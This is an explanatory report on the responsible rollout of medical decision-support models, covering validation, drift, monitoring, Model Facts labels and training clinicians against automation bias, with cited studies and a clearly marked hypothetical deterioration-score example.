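# Responsible Rollout of Decision-Support Models: Monitoring, User Training and Intervention After Release

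## Decision-support models and why testing before release is not enough

A decision-support model is a computer model whose output informs a decision that a person formally makes. The output may be a risk score, an alert or a recommendation, and the person may be a clinician, a caseworker, a judge or a loan officer. Responsible rollout begins when the model goes live. It consists of telling users what the model can and cannot do, training them, releasing the model in stages, monitoring it, and pausing or withdrawing it when something goes wrong. Most of the measured evidence on this work comes from health care.

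The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), describes medical decision-support tools as software that can "enhance, inform and/or influence" a professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgement. One of its examples estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency keeps closer oversight of a tool that predicts such an event within the next 24 hours because, in its view, a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. A person can therefore have formal authority over a decision but little practical chance to question the tool.

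### From input to outcome

A hypothetical hospital tool predicts deterioration, defined as an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Every hour, it reads a patient's pulse, blood pressure and recent laboratory results from the electronic health record and computes a score. A score of 0.18 means an 18% chance of deterioration, which is above the hospital's 10% threshold and triggers an alert on a nurse's screen. The nurse examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor, who decides whether to move the patient. A day later, the record shows whether the patient deteriorated, and the hospital can check the score against this confirmed outcome.

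Even an accurate model achieves nothing if the person who receives its alert does not know what to do with it. The first question in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, is therefore what decision a tool changes. The answer has to be more specific than "predicts deterioration", because staff need to know whether the alert calls for a bedside check, more tests or a transfer.

The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the tool. The deployer, here the hospital, puts it to use. The nurse and the doctor are its users, and the patient is the affected person, who may never see the score. In a welfare office, the four parties might be a software firm, a city, a caseworker and a claimant. A hospital that builds its own model is both developer and deployer.

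### What the usual measures measure

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a ward and 50 of them deteriorate. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags. At 80% sensitivity, it flags 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. At 90% specificity, it wrongly flags 95 of the other 950 patients. The nurses see 135 alerts, of which 40 are correct. That share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value.

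Now the hospital extends the tool to a quieter ward, where only 20 patients in 1,000 deteriorate.

| | First ward | Quieter ward |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate, per 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| True flags | 40 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 4 |
| False flags | 95 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 14% |

Sensitivity and specificity are the same on both wards, but a nurse who used to find real trouble behind about one alert in three now finds it behind one in seven. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, gives the general rule that predictive values depend on how common the condition is.

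All these figures apply to a single threshold, whereas the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) covers every threshold. It is the probability that a random true case gets a higher score than a random non-case, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, it can miss large errors in the estimated risks. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

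Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a score of 20%, for example, about 20 in 100 should deteriorate. A model can do well on AUROC and badly on calibration, or the reverse. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 new patients, its AUROC was 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than its estimates implied. Statisticians often use a slope to summarise one aspect of calibration, the spread of the estimates. A slope of 1 means the spread is right. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, too high for the patients most at risk and too low for those least at risk.

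None of this settles whether a hospital should use the tool. That depends on what the errors cost, and the threshold already contains a judgement about cost. A threshold of 10% means that the hospital will accept up to nine false alarms for each true one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which puts this judgement into the arithmetic:

net benefit = (true flags ÷ patients) − (false flags ÷ patients) × t ÷ (1 − t)

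where t is the threshold. For the invented tool, t ÷ (1 − t) is one ninth. The first ward gets 0.040 − 0.095/9, or about 0.029, and the quieter ward gets 0.016 − 0.098/9, or about 0.005. Having no tool scores zero, so the tool still helps on the quieter ward, but more than four fifths of its value has gone. The result is also fragile. The quieter ward gets about six false alarms for each true one, and if its nurses could spare time for only four, they would be better off without the tool. Van Calster and colleagues accordingly reject any direct step from good discrimination and calibration to the claim that a model can aid decisions.

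### Tests before release

Developers mostly test models on retrospective data, meaning records of past cases with known outcomes. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, distinguishes three kinds of validation. In internal validation, developers hold back some of the records and score the model on those, which shows whether it learned a general pattern or only memorised its cases. Temporal validation uses later records from the same health system and gives a first indication of whether the pattern lasts. External validation tests the model in a different institution or setting, where its performance can drop sharply. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alert whose AUROC in external validation was far below the advertised figure.

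Developers can also test models, especially language models, on simulated cases and examination questions. These tests can cover rare or dangerous situations without risk to anyone, but their patient descriptions are tidier than those in real care. Bielick and colleagues report that only 5% of 519 studies of language models in health care used real patient data. They also cite stress tests in which leading models gave correct answers even after testers had removed critical inputs, which suggests that the models were exploiting some feature of the tests.

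Past records can differ from the live feed. *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model* reports that when a Danish team connected a leukaemia model with 84 input variables to a working record system, values for key variables were missing unexpectedly often. Nobody acts on the output in a retrospective test, so the test cannot show how users will respond. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) on measuring AI devices in real use states that retrospective tests and static benchmarks can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how devices will behave in a changing clinic. Many devices have had little evaluation beyond these.

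Kopanitsa's own data show how far a tool's performance can fall over time. The study followed four tools in one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. All four had met their acceptance criteria, and nobody retrained them or changed their thresholds. Like the invented tool, one predicted transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 in validation to 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. The tool still ranked patients fairly well, but the risk estimates that determine who crosses the threshold had become unreliable. The other three also declined, though unevenly. An outpatient diagnostic tool lost only 0.02 of AUROC and an imaging tool lost 0.07.

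It is hard to know how typical these four tools are, because the study has one author, covers one organisation and keeps the tools anonymous. It also left out tools that staff had frequently retrained or adjusted, so its results describe only tools that were mostly left alone. Still, all four had passed testing before release and later got worse.

### How a tool that passed can still fail

A model may perform differently at a new site because the equipment there is different. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past breast-screening examinations from six Swiss sites, using the same threshold for all of them. The AI flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens machines but 65.7% on Philips machines. According to an executive at the developer, the training images had come mostly from Siemens, GE and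 Hologic machines. Only 35 women in the Philips group had cancer, so the true figure for Philips could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 81%. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machines increased the share of cancers flagged to only 77.1%, and Blum and colleagues raise the possibility of withdrawing the AI from some devices.

Conditions can also change where a tool is already in use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies these changes by what shifts. In covariate shift, the inputs change, perhaps because the patients are older, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons. The two invented wards differ in this way, which is why sensitivity and specificity stayed the same after the move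 but positive predictive value did not. In concept drift, the same inputs come to imply a different risk, for instance after a change in treatment.

Google's mammography AI needed a new threshold when it moved from historical data to current screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a first test on 115,973 mammograms from 2015 and 2016, in which the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. In 2023 the team ran it silently at two London screening services, recording its output without letting it affect care. With a threshold based on the 2016 data, the AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team reset the threshold after about two weeks. The AUROC was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so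 the AI still ranked cases as well as before, but the old threshold no longer suited the new data. The paper does not isolate the cause. New equipment may have contributed, since in the older data the AI's flag rate was 10.9% with a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% with its predecessor.

People also use tools in ways that nobody planned. The hospital tested the invented deterioration score as a prompt for bedside checks, but staff might start using it to decide who gets the last intensive-care bed, and nobody would have measured its errors for that purpose. *Real time machine learning prediction of next generation sequencing test results* (Kim, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder, real case at Stanford, involving a model that predicts whether a genetic test for blood cancers will find a mutation. The team wanted to compare the model's predictions with the attending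 physician's own estimates at the moment of ordering, but a nurse or supporting clinician usually placed the order, so they had to gather the estimates by email. This only complicated a study, but in routine use an alert tied to the order would have shown its advice to the wrong person.

Changes to the software around a model can also affect its performance. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* that a commercial AI recalled about three times as many women after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment. They cut recall rates from 47.7% to 13.0% by recalibrating the decision threshold. An update need not do this much damage. During the Stanford study, a new version of the record system changed the names of medications, but the model's AUROC was 0.77 in the live test, compared with 0.76 on past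 data. However, the live test was too small to rule out a real decline, as its 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.87.

### What monitoring after release is for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this gap in its report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. There Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial working operation. Monitoring is any type of measurement in that period, potentially continuous, and they divide it into six categories that run from functionality to large-scale impacts. They give it three purposes:

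1. to validate that the system works reliably and as expected in real conditions;
2. to track unforeseen outputs and drift;
3. to identify unexpected consequences of bringing AI into new or changing contexts.

Rao and colleagues wrote mainly about generative AI, which can give different outputs for identical inputs. A conventional risk score normally gives the same output for the same input, so for most decision-support models the second purpose is essentially to track changes in the data. The third covers what users do with the tool, which accuracy figures don't measure.

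Their definition is loose enough that a single check soon after launch would count as monitoring. Kopanitsa's deterioration tool would have shown almost no problems in such a check if the hospital had looked only at AUROC. To detect slow decline, monitoring has to measure the live tool, its users and its effects repeatedly.

Few developers appear to plan for surveillance after release. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health care tools had such a plan. Hospitals do somewhat better. Bielick and colleagues cite figures showing that, among 2,425 US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% checked for bias. Rates were lower at rural hospitals and at those serving the most deprived areas.

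## What users are told about the tool

Monitoring can take months to reveal a decline in a tool's performance. Until then, a nurse who receives an alert can rely only on personal judgement and whatever the hospital has written about the tool. This written guidance should let the nurse work out whether the tool applies to the patient, how often it errs and for which patients, how to respond to an alert, and whom to tell when an output looks wrong.

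A tool that works as designed can still mislead people who apply it to the wrong patients. INFLUENCE, for example, estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) cites its use in decisions about primary therapy, which led to inadequate treatment recommendations.

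Users also need a way to complain. At Duke University's health system, staff who used Sepsis Watch, a tool that predicts sepsis, could send written comments through its web application. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes this channel alongside interviews, group discussions and a governance committee of administrators, physicians and nurses.

### Three kinds of document

A model card is a one- or two-page record, written by a model's developer, of the model's training data, intended uses and performance. Google introduced model cards mainly as a way for developers to inform one another. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the card is the README file stored with the model, so it stays current only if the developer edits it whenever the model changes. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant called the standard card "fantastic for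 an engineer" but was unsure what the engineer's client would need. Another thought it looked more like the summary of an academic paper.

The Model Facts label grew out of a question about misuse, which Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) recount in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*. A team at Duke had built a model that estimated, at admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital, and had agreed to use it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. Someone then asked whether it could also triage patients for intensive care.

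*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes the Duke team's early one-page fact sheet, which warns against using the mortality model to prioritise intensive-care admissions or to limit care. Those uses would be unsafe because the model learned from patients who received treatment. A low predicted risk might mean that a patient was in little danger, or that doctors usually rescued such patients. Sendak and colleagues recall a pneumonia model, described by Microsoft researchers in 2015, that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used those predictions to ration care might have withheld the treatment that made the risk low.

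The label that Sendak and colleagues published in 2020 covers how a model computes its score, how it performs, how to use it and when not to. In their example for a sepsis model, they warn against using it after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in an intensive care unit without further evaluation, or to assign treatment automatically. Each label applies to one version at one site. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label with its own performance figures, and a committee should approve it, much as hospital committees oversee medicines.

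Duke expanded the form in 2025 to cover 31 items that US rules then required for predictive tools in certified health-record software. The new template, Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025), has about 50 fields, including new ones for monitoring and the criteria for updating the model. Its performance table has separate rows for training data, past local data, live local data and outside data. The warnings include a line headed "Discontinue use if", so the hospital has to consider when to stop using the tool before anything has gone wrong. However, a completed copy would be hard to fit on one page, which was much of the original's appeal.

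A purchased tool comes with instructions for use, which the developer writes for all customers. The instructions can therefore describe the intended patients, the inputs and the known hazards, but not the false-alarm rate on a particular ward. They are also the natural place for facts that only the developer has. For example, the Swiss screening sites in the study by Blum and colleagues would have had good reason to want to know that few of the AI's training images came from Philips machines. A hospital that builds its own tool must write down all this information itself.

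| | Model card | Model Facts label | Instructions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer | The developer | The local team, with clinicians | The developer |
| Main readers | Other developers and technical staff | Clinicians who receive the output | Staff who buy, install or use the tool |
| Covers | The model in general | One version at one site | One version at every site |
| Staying current | The developer edits the card when the model changes | The local team issues a new label when the model, the site or the figures change | The developer should reissue them with each release |

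### A label for the invented tool

The deterioration tool from the previous section might have a label like the one below, in which Ward 1 is the first ward and Ward 2 is the quieter one.

| Deterioration score, version 2.1 | For use on Ward 1 |
|---|---|
| What it estimates | The chance of an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, updated hourly |
| What to do | At 10% or above, examine the patient within 15 minutes and decide whether to call a doctor. If a patient looks unwell, act without waiting for an alert |
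| How often it errs | About 7 in 10 alerts are false alarms. The tool misses about 1 in 5 patients who deteriorate |
| For whom | No separate figures yet by age, sex or ethnic group |
| Not fit for | Choosing who gets an intensive-care bed; limiting treatment; children; pregnant patients; patients already in intensive care |
| Other wards | On Ward 2, about 6 in 7 alerts are false alarms. Ward 2 needs its own label |
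| Stop using it if | The score has not updated for two hours |
| Source of figures | 1,000 patients on Ward 1, April to September 2026 |
| Recheck by | 31 March 2027, or at once after a change to the record system or laboratory equipment |
| Report a problem | Patient safety desk, extension 4400, at any hour |

The label deliberately omits the AUROC, which Sendak and colleagues argue does not help a clinician decide how to respond to an alert. A clinician interviewed by Mingels and colleagues similarly said that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance between sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand.

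Even the plain figures are less certain than they look, because only 50 of the 1,000 patients deteriorated. The true share of missed cases could plausibly be from about 1 in 9 to 1 in 3. A fuller version kept by the hospital should give that range.

Duke's template has a date of last update but no date after which the figures expire. A recheck date is worth adding because an old figure looks just like a new one. Setting it at six months is a guess based on Kopanitsa's study, in which a similar tool's risk estimates became less reliable within its first six months of use.

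### What the documents leave out

For many medical AI products, the public record lacks the information needed to complete even this short label. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports on a review of 903 devices by the cardiologist George Siontis and colleagues. Clinical performance studies were available for 505 of the devices (55.9%) at the time of clearance. For almost a quarter of the devices, the manufacturer stated that it had done no such study, and for almost a fifth, the documents did not specify whether it had done one.

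There was less information on how often a tool errs, and for whom. Of the 505 devices with studies, 145 had information by sex and 117 by age, or about 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. Sensitivity and specificity were also typically missing. The review covered public regulatory documents, so some manufacturers may have given their customers more. Radiology accounted for 77% of the devices. Many decision-support tools never go through FDA device review, so their buyers don't have even these documents to consult.

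Where warnings exist, they are often vague. Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight experts who develop or implement medical AI. Many of these experts said that developers fill in the sections on limitations too loosely, and one said that developers without much clinical background struggle to judge what is critical. The clinicians wanted to know which patients had been left out of the training data and how many were in it. Duke's 2025 template covers the exclusions but has no field for the number of patients.

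Adoption of model cards has also been slow. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) reports a search of the code-sharing site GitHub that found one repository using a toolkit for producing model cards and 23 that recognisably followed the format. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a more recent European study of clinical practice, describes model cards as not yet widely used.

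### Whether anyone reads them

Very little research measures what users do with these documents. In December 2025 ONC, the US office that sets certification rules for health-record software, proposed dropping the 31-item requirement, and it has since made the change final. ONC wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the items. It also had no evidence that the disclosures had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.

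This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the requirement had been in force for less than a year, and ONC did not describe any attempt to count how often people opened the documents. ONC relied on developers, who bore the cost of producing the documents, for its claim that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use them. Health-record systems could show how often the documents are opened by logging each time a user opens one, but nobody appears to have published such a count.

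Mingels and colleagues interviewed clinicians after showing them the same model described in three formats: a model card, a Model Facts label and a checklist for academic papers. The clinicians liked the first page of the Model Facts label best and the model card least, but found none of the three sufficient. The study used a small convenience sample, showed everyone the formats in the same order, and recorded stated preferences rather than behaviour. Many of the clinicians also said that they or their colleagues would not have time to read up on a model. Mingels and colleagues cite an earlier study in which health care staff did not understand the label's performance table.

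Patients have given more encouraging answers. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, a survey experiment with about 1,340 participants, 84% said an AI label was easy to understand. However, they were rating their own understanding, and they did not have to respond to an alert at the time.

One experiment tested the effect of better documentation, but on software developers' choices rather than clinical ones. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), researchers added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had short cards or none. The sample was small, the results differed between the two batches, and a holiday may have reduced use after the first batch of cards was added. Even a clear rise in use would not have shown that anyone used the models more safely.

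No published study appears to have tracked whether reading a label changes clinicians' decisions. The closest to a documented success is the Duke mortality model, whose team recognised a dangerous use and wrote a warning against it. But they discovered the danger in a conversation about workflow, before the fact sheet existed. The AI experts in the Dutch interviews likewise expected prototype tests and practice sessions to reveal misuse. Much of a label's value probably comes from getting developers and clinicians to write it together. If so, a hospital will gain little by copying the developer's text into a template.

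### The case for short labels, and who carries the burden

Sendak and colleagues argue that the essential facts about a model should come with the tool and fit on a page, because clinicians often use models without consulting the published research. They point to Drug Facts boxes, short summaries of a medicine's benefits and harms, which researchers have tested in several randomised trials. They wrote that their own label, however, needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Six years later, Mingels and colleagues still described it as not thoroughly tested.

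The main objection to disclosure is that it moves the work of preventing harm from the developer to a busy user. If a developer lists 20 inappropriate uses, a nurse on a night shift has to remember them. Clinicians in the Dutch study expected users to skip disclaimers or forget them. Some of the AI experts preferred that the software refuse to score patients outside its scope. Clinicians were divided on this. One pointed out that some people in their sixties function like people over 80, so a fixed age limit would override a judgement that doctors ought to make. Blocking the deterioration score for patients already in intensive care is easier to defend, because the event it predicts has already happened to them.

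Defenders of longer documents reply that the main readers are procurement officers and quality committees, not the nurse. Michael Craige, a company founder, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) that these readers need standard disclosures to compare and audit products. Without such disclosures, every hospital must write its own questions for every tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) takes the same view and advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and to require them again with each model update.

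This is a good argument for keeping the long document, though it is no better tested than the short label. ONC found no public evidence that administrators had used the disclosures either. But a committee has more time to read than a nurse does, and it can refuse to buy a tool or switch it off. It probably makes sense to divide the information by reader. The committee would get the full record, and the nurse would get a few lines on the alert screen about what to do, how often the alert is wrong and whom to call. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* proposes a similar split, with a first layer written at a US sixth-grade reading level (age 11 or 12) and technical detail available separately.

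## Training users to judge the tool's advice

A nurse who has read the label for the hypothetical deterioration score knows that about 7 in 10 alerts are false alarms, but not whether the current alert is one of them. Hospitals that rely on staff to catch a tool's errors assume that trained people can tell which alerts are false. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output.

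### Three aims of training

Training can teach people to operate a tool, to know its limits, or to spot a wrong output in a particular case. Operating the deterioration score means finding it on the screen, seeing which readings went into it and recording a response. Knowing its limits means knowing what is on the label. Spotting a wrong output could mean, for example, realising that a patient's score of 0.18 reflects an alarming pulse reading from a loose sensor.

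In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Measuring it requires counting both the incorrect outputs a user rejects and the correct outputs they accept. Suppose nurses work through 20 practice outputs, 10 of which are wrong. A nurse who rejects everything catches all 10 errors but also discards 10 correct outputs, while a nurse who accepts everything keeps the 10 correct outputs but misses every error. A quiz on the tool's label would not measure this skill, because either nurse could get full marks.

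Knowing a tool's error rate does not help users tell which alerts are wrong, because the rate is the same for every alert. Users need evidence from outside the tool and a reason to check it at the time of the alert. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

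Skill at the underlying task helps users resist wrong advice, but it is not enough either. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

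### Trained physicians and planted errors

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians with AI training could resist wrong advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from 20 June to 15 August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases with the usual reference sources, and could also consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had access to unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

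One of the cases described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that grew worse during the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis. Bihorac (2026) recounts in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* that the altered advice gave her diagnosis as ALS, a different disease. It cited as support an electromyogram, a test of muscle activity, that was not in the case.

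Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the participants' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% in the group given sound advice and 73.3% in the group given planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20 points in the preprint. Participants' first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% of cases in the sound-advice group and 76.1% in the other.

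These averages probably understate how much a planted error affected participants who read it. Half of the recommendations in the second group were sound, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Everyone in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that this training did not remove the harm of wrong advice. No untrained group faced the same errors, so the trial cannot show how much harm the training prevented, and it does not show that training is useless. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 trained physicians completed a similar exercise without planted errors. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those without. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues,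 2024) had found almost no such benefit among 50 US physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their scores as 76% with a model and 74% without. Training may explain part of the difference, but the Pakistani physicians also had more to gain, since those without a model scored much lower than their US counterparts.

Qazi's trial had no group working without AI, so the 14 points measure the difference between getting bad advice and getting good advice. To compare bad advice with no advice, Bihorac cites a 2023 study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US clinicians systematically biased predictions. The clinicians' accuracy on cases of acute respiratory failure was 11.3 points lower than their own unaided accuracy.

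In response to the Qazi trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect resembles what any wrong information would do to a physician's reasoning, whatever its source. The trial cannot rule this out, because nobody received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. Other evidence gives them some support. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or a human specialist. That does not prove that they would be equally vulnerable to errors from both. But *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an earlier experiment with chest X-rays in which some advice was labelled as AI and some as human, and physicians failed to filter out the inaccurate advice.

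The reply is probably right about the psychology, which affects what a course should teach. If wrong information misleads people whatever its source, general suspicion of AI will not protect them much. They need the habit of checking claims against the record, which in the myasthenia case would have meant looking for the electromyogram. The reply does less to reduce the practical worry, because a colleague's mistaken opinion usually affects a few patients, while a faulty model can repeat the same mistake for every user until somebody notices.

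### A warning at the moment of decision

In a follow-up trial, the same team tried adding a warning to the advice (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians, all of whom could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. This time both groups faced planted errors in three cases. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also received a nudge, a prompt that steers attention without restricting choice. The nudge showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a red, amber or green light. The ratings were the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

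The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small. The trial also cannot show how much each of the nudge's two parts contributed. The traffic light did more than direct attention, because it gave physicians a second opinion from three other models. Planted errors may have been easier for those models to detect than ChatGPT's own errors, some of which they might also make. A conventional risk score has no obvious equivalent, although its screen could warn that an input is missing or outside the normal range.

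OpenAI has since replaced both models in these trials, and newer ones may err less often. The results are still relevant because the researchers set the number of errors themselves and measured how physicians responded. Rarer errors could even be harder to catch. In both trials, half of the recommendations were wrong for the physicians who faced planted errors, which gave them much more reason to stay alert than a tool that is nearly always right would.

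### Why ordinary use may not teach the lesson

Two online experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) cast doubt on whether hospital staff will learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. In the first, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with a made-up disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. After each decision to give or withhold the drug, the physician saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

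The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, simply because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. A physician who compared overall recovery rates would think the AI had been right. To discover the error, the physician would have to compare treated with untreated patients within each group.

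In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and patients recovered 70% of the time with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct answer was zero for both. Across the two experiments, 223 physicians saw results that contradicted the labels and, on average, kept believing the labels.

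The task was artificial. Participants had no patient histories, could only choose whether to treat, and were not told whether the AI had been validated. They were recruited from an online survey platform and reported their own professions. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the findings to real decisions. They also expected physicians with more favourable attitudes to AI to follow the labels more closely, but they found no significant effect in the first experiment, the only one that measured attitudes. A questionnaire about trust may be a poor way to find out who needs more training.

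### Practice with planted errors

Some kinds of training can reduce automation bias, although *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential 2010 review, concluded that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The idea of letting trainees experience a tool's failures comes from industrial simulations, including one reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008).

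In one experiment, engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of ten faults, and the experimenters made sure they learned of both.

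In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. By the second missed fault, the gap had almost closed, at 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. On a hospital ward, learning it that way would have harmed a patient.

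The aid misdiagnosed the final fault, and about 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with no real difference between the groups. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch for them but had not improved how they handled wrong diagnoses. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, trainees who saw false diagnoses during training checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely when the aid raised no alarm. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training has to include failures of every main function.

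Each group had only about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern is still useful for training. Staff who use the invented deterioration score will see plenty of false alarms without a trainer's help. They will rarely notice a patient who deteriorates while the score stays low, so that is the error most worth planting in training cases.

Users also have to check the advice well. A fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading needed to disprove it.

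Medical educators have begun to use planted errors in training, mostly before the method's effect has been tested. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI in sepsis care, recommends simulations with intentionally wrong AI advice. It also recommends that clinicians first assess the patient independently and pause whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot for second-year medical students that combines a lecture on AI's limits with practice on a chatbot. Neither compares clinicians who practised on planted errors with clinicians who did not, so hospitals cannot tell from them whether such practice helps.

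### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to protect a user's judgement is to ask for it before showing the tool's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs, one that showed the advice only on request and one that delayed it by 30 seconds. Their 199 online participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

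When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice and explanation chose its wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those using designs that encouraged thought first. These designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the benefit cannot be attributed to deciding first in particular. On the same questions, participants with no AI chose the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% with the designs that encouraged thought and 8% with immediate advice. Participants who reported more trust in the AI tended to follow its errors more.

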